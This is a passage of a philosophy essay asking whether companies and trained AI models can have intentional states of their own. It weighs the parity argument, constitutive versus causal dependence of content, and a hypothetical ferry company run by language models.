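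Migle Laukyte explored the parallel in articles from 2014 and 2017, which List calls the most extensive earlier discussion he knows of. List reports that she used similar conditions to argue that AI systems could be responsible for what they do, and that she held that his and Pettit's case for treating groups as persons essentially carries over to AI. The organisers of a 2025 workshop in Istanbul, *Social Ontology Faces the Future II*, referred to a "deep analogy" between collective and artificial agents and noted that philosophers often ask almost identical questions about the two.

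### The parity argument

One can turn the analogy into an argument:

1. If some companies have intentional states of their own, they have them because they represent their surroundings, have aims and act on both.
2. Some trained models also represent their surroundings, have aims and act on both.
3. So if some companies have intentional states of their own, some trained models do too.

Anyone who accepts corporate beliefs and aims then has to accept them in models. Gabriel Hallevy makes this kind of argument about criminal liability. He says courts already hold companies liable even though they are abstract, so it would be unreasonable not to do the same for AI systems, which simulate human attributes much better than companies do.

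The argument also works in reverse. Anyone who is sure that no model has intentional states of its own has to deny them to companies too. *Machine Intentions* discusses Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument that machines can't act because actions require intentions. Someone who agreed with Baker about machines and accepted step 3 would conclude that companies have no intentions either.

These two seemingly opposed uses of the argument both depend on the claim that if some companies have intentional states of their own, some models do too. That claim still allows some models to have such states when no companies do. Ruling this out would require showing that companies have whatever gives models their states, and meeting List's conditions isn't enough to show this if it matters where the content comes from.

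A critic can also reject step 1. Perhaps companies have beliefs because their members understand things, and models have nothing comparable. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that the comparison fails because a company, unlike an AI system, consists of agents and acts through them.

Much of the work on the parallel between companies and machines is about moral responsibility, partly because both can do harm for which no individual seems sufficiently to blame. List cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List accepts that such a gap in responsibility doesn't prove that there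 is a further agent to blame. A hurricane can also do harm for which nobody is to blame, and it isn't an agent. The differences between companies and models are better evidence about their intentional states than a gap in responsibility is.

### Made of people or made by people

In a footnote, List grants that people usually constitute a group agent, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. He and Pettit hold that a company's attitudes can't change unless its members' attitudes do. But a model's developers could all change their minds, or die, without any change in the finished model.

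This is roughly the distinction between constitutive and causal dependence. It favours models, because the objection from derived content requires constitutive dependence, which companies are more likely to have. That may seem surprising, since a company is made of people and so looks closer to having a mind than a list of numbers does.

Bhargava and Velasquez illustrate the difference with a program that approves mortgages in a racist pattern because a racist wrote it. The program would not change if the programmer gave up his racist beliefs, but if all the members of a racist group gave up theirs, they would begin to remove the group's racist policies.

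They are right about the program, but a company can be slower to change than they suggest. A lender might refuse applicants from certain postcodes under an old rule whose racist purpose everyone has forgotten. Its staff could all sincerely oppose racism and still apply the rule. When they repeal the rule, they change how the lender works rather than merely reinterpreting it. So the example shows that members control what a company does, but not that their opinions settle what its states mean.

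The same caution applies to List's footnote. A person's beliefs depend constitutively on her neurons, but that doesn't make their content derived. The content of a company's attitude is derived only where it consists in what people think, accept or intend. This is true of a regret the board declares, but doubtful for an aim nobody at the company knows about.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) give a stronger reason to think that companies depend on their members. People set up a group for a purpose, which becomes the core of the group's values, and they design the procedure by which it reflects on what to do. If the group then reaches a view that none of them shares, it does so because they wanted a group that could do so. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that it would be unfair to hold the group itself morally responsible.

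They admit that this argument doesn't fully apply to robots, which at some point begin to act without continuous human control. They still say that a robot's agency depends "in a constitutive way" on its makers, but they mean that engineers designed and built its capacities. That dependence is causal, since the engineers don't have to keep thinking anything for the robot to keep those capacities.

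Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need a different argument against robots, and they take it from Alfred Mele's work on autonomy. In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into having Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and would defend her way of life. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

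Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in Beth's position. Even a robot that learns needs some objective to start with, such as a reward function to maximise, and it can't get rid of an objective its engineers gave it. Hakli and Mäkelä think this history would prevent robots from being responsible for their actions, even if robots had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values.

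This may be right about responsibility, but it doesn't support the objection from derived content. Beth's new thoughts are about philosophy, and the dean can't make them about gardening by changing his mind. She also writes her papers intentionally. Someone can lack autonomy and still be an agent with content of her own. A reward used in training also isn't automatically an aim of the trained model. Developers use the reward to adjust the weights, and the finished model need not represent it at all. Determining what the model pursues requires evidence about its behaviour and internal states.

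### Members who vote and members who read

No impossibility theorem shows that an AI system's attitudes differ from those of the people around it. A reviewer suggested to List that this makes the case for AI agency weaker than the case for group agency, which is supported by such a theorem. List replies that the case for group agency needed the theorem only because members' attitudes determine the group's, so the group's attitudes might seem to be nothing more than the members' attitudes. Nobody's attitudes determine a model's in that way, so there isn't the same reason for doubt.

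His reply is convincing. The theorem concerns how a group's judgements relate to its members' judgements, so it doesn't bear directly on either causal or constitutive dependence of content. The members needn't be human. Three language models that voted separately on cause, intent and malice could convict a defendant whom each of them considered not guilty. The lack of a theorem about single models therefore favours neither side.

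A more important difference is that a company's employees understand its documents. When a passenger writes to Island Ferries to complain, the company can give a sensible answer because a clerk reads the letter. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if we can challenge it with reasons and get reasons in return. A company may be conversable only because its members are, and a model has no members from whom it could get this ability. In reply, List argues that different mechanisms can produce conversability, and that what matters is whether the system as a whole has it. In 2021 he did not claim that truly conversable AI systems existed. Language models can now answer objections and explain their answers, which strengthens his reply.

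This difference in constitutive dependence favours companies on whether any understanding is involved, because the clerk certainly understands the complaint, but it favours models on whether the content belongs to the whole. A critic can always say that the company's understanding is really the clerk's. No single weight in a model understands anything, so the critic has to trace the model's content to people outside it or deny that its states have content.

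### Charters and learned states

People can sometimes change the meaning of a company's charter just by agreeing on a new one. Suppose the stated purpose in Island Ferries' charter is "to serve the island", and a causeway later connects the island to a smaller one. "The island" now includes both if everyone with authority over the charter agrees that it does.

Nobody can reinterpret a learned state so easily. If Anthropic announced that the Texas pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku now stood for California, the model would still use it to answer that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. On any theory that bases content on causal role or selection, this is a difference in constitutive dependence that favours models over companies.

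However, it compares a company's documents with a model's internal states, and models also work from documents. The instructions that Andon Labs gave to its simulated vending business got their meaning from how people use English. And if teleosemantics is true, companies can have states, such as the importers' "hold" mark, that resemble a model's learned states. The contrast between a charter and a learned state therefore exists within both companies and models. Models have far more learned states, and companies rely much more on documents, so the contrast still favours models overall, but it can't show that every corporate state is derived.

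### Running without people

Once running, a model may need little or no human input. List adds that evolutionary methods could produce AI systems that no one designed or operated. Companies, by contrast, need human intelligence as a component, "at least for now", as Kuipers puts it in slides on corporate intelligence.

This difference in continuing causal dependence favours neither side by itself. A vending machine can run all night unattended, but its owners still determine whether accepting a coin was a mistake. A patient on a ventilator depends on other people to stay alive, but her beliefs are her own. Independence matters more when it lasts long enough for a thing to learn from its own successes and failures. Dennett's survival robot had four centuries to do this, while many models stop learning when their developers stop training them.

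Bhargava and Velasquez grant, for the sake of argument, that companies have beliefs and intentions. They argue that a company that does something wrong still nearly always has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do. They compare it to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that she has to commit a crime. An AI system has no members to force it, so they suggest that arguing directly for the responsibility of AI may be easier than arguing from the responsibility of companies.

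The comparison treats a company's members as outsiders who interfere with it, but nobody excuses a person because her own neurons made her act. Bhargava and Velasquez can reply that neurons, unlike members, are not agents with plans of their own. This reply is fair when a few directors impose their will on a company, but less persuasive in the murder case, since none of the judges wanted the court to convict.

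### Four possible verdicts

The disanalogies allow someone to treat companies and models differently, but only with the help of further premises. There are four possible verdicts on whether some companies, and some trained models, act on content of their own:

| Verdict | Premises it needs | Whose texts support it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Intentional states require consciousness, which both lack. Alternatively, the content of both depends constitutively on people, and such content is never a thing's own. | Searle, about groups and about computers that merely run programs |
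| Both | It is enough to represent things, have aims and act on both, whatever the source of the content. Alternatively, both can acquire original content through selection or learning. | List, about well-organised groups and sophisticated AI systems; Laukyte, about responsibility and personhood |
| Companies only | A company can make its members' understanding its own, and models have no comparable source of content. | French, for the half about companies |
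| Models only | Training gives some models original content and aims, while corporate attitudes consist in what people accept or attribute. | Coelho Mollo and Millière, for the claim that some models' states have content independently of interpreters |

Hakli and Mäkelä don't belong in any row. They deny that groups and robots are morally responsible, but they are prepared to grant agency to both. Bhargava and Velasquez come closest to the last row, since Velasquez denies that companies have real intentions, but they don't assert that any AI system has real intentions.

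The argument from consciousness for "neither" is the more secure of the two, because it doesn't require every state of a company or a model to depend on interpreters. But it may not always give companies and models the same verdict. List argued in 2021 that consciousness seems to need highly integrated processing with massive internal feedback, as in the mammalian cortex, and that neither companies nor conventional computers have it. He thought future computers built more like brains might have it, but companies probably never would. If he is right, someone who accepts Searle's connection principle could one day have to move from "neither" to "models only". Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States, however, suggests that large groups might qualify before models do.

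The "companies only" position is hard to defend. Its supporters must reject step 2 of the original objection, since they think a company can make borrowed content its own. They then need a reason why a model can't do the same with what it learned from human text. They could say that a company's members are still there to explain and correct what it says, while the people who wrote the model's training text are not. But people who talk to a model correct it too, and many employees work from manuals whose authors have left.

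"Models only" lacks supporters, but the arguments about constitutive dependence make it more plausible than that suggests. Its weak point is the claim about companies, which has to cover their routines as well as their resolutions. A single corporate routine with original content and a suitable role in guiding action would be a counterexample.

### A ferry company run by models

Companies and trained models are harder to separate when the models work inside a company. In July 2025 Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop whose two themes were the analogy between AI and group agents, and whether AI systems could be members of group agents (PhilEvents, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, 2025). The Institute's agenda included a keynote by Kendy Hess on organisational structure as AI technology and a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group of people and AI systems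 can be blameworthy. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects that such groups may soon be normal.

Suppose Ruth and Mary hand most of Island Ferries' decisions to three language models. One sets fares, one deals with suppliers and one answers passengers. The models send one another messages, and each month a contractor trains all three further on the company's results. People still sail the boats, but the sisters' only remaining job is to approve the accounts once a year.

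When a rival announces a new service, the first model cuts fares, the second leases the only spare mooring and the third starts selling cheap season tickets. Ludwig would normally say that the company acted through employees whose intentions explain what it did, but no employee intended any of this. He could say that the models had the intentions, or that nobody did and the company resembles a poacher's trap. The second answer is awkward because the models responded to a new situation in three ways that fit together.

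Tuomela and Mäkelä hold that members attribute attitudes to their group, and that members who are individual human beings have intrinsic intentionality. If only the sisters count as members of Island Ferries, the company has no attitude towards the mooring, because neither sister has heard of the mooring. If the models count too, the company gets its attitudes from things whose own intentionality is disputed.

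The "companies only" verdict faces a serious difficulty. Suppose models replaced a company's clerks one at a time over five years and dealt with suppliers and passengers just as the clerks had. If the company's beliefs depended on its members' understanding, the company gradually lost those beliefs, although it went on buying fuel and answering letters. A supporter of the verdict can accept that consequence or say that the models understand their work well enough to take the clerks' place. But a supporter who says the latter gives up the claim that only companies qualify.

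Anyone who defends "models only" has to explain why each of the three models has aims but the three together can't have one. A model is itself made of many parts that pass signals to one another, and training fits those parts to a common task. The contractor's monthly training likewise adjusts everyone's habits at Island Ferries to the same result, so the defender can't reply that the company lacks such a procedure, as they might about an ordinary firm.

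The models might also develop a signal whose meaning nobody at the company knows. Suppose the purchasing model marks late quotations from the boatyard "amber". The yard is usually late when it is busy repairing the rival's boat, and passengers then have no alternative to Island Ferries. Training therefore strengthens both the purchasing model's use of the mark and the fares model's tendency to raise prices in response. Mary reads the messages and assumes "amber" is a weather warning.

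On a theory like Millikan's, "amber" could come to mean that the rival's boat is out of service, whatever Mary thinks. Unlike the importers' "hold" mark, it could also figure in other decisions, such as adding sailings or delaying a discount, so it would be closer to a belief. The belief might be the company's rather than either model's, because one model applies the mark and the other acts on it. A critic who thinks belief requires consciousness would still deny that the mark was a belief, but couldn't trace its content to the sisters or a clerk.

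Responsibility for such a company's conduct is a separate matter. Christian Neuhäuser has suggested that the artificial members of a mixed group could be partly responsible for what it does. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. Even if that is correct, "amber" could still be about the rival's boat.

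### Intent in law

Courts don't have to choose among the four verdicts. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that judges infer legal intent from conduct, impute it from one party to another and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction, so it has never simply described what is in someone's mind. They recommend treating AI systems as agents without legal personhood, whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable human principals. The law already does something similar when it holds employers liable for what their employees do at work.

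Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, complain that lawyers and ethicists too often treat corporate agency as a means to some other end. That complaint reasonably applies to anyone who cites a legal ruling as evidence that companies have minds. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that corporate personhood could be a legal precedent for robot personhood, but deny that it shows anything about what robots can do.
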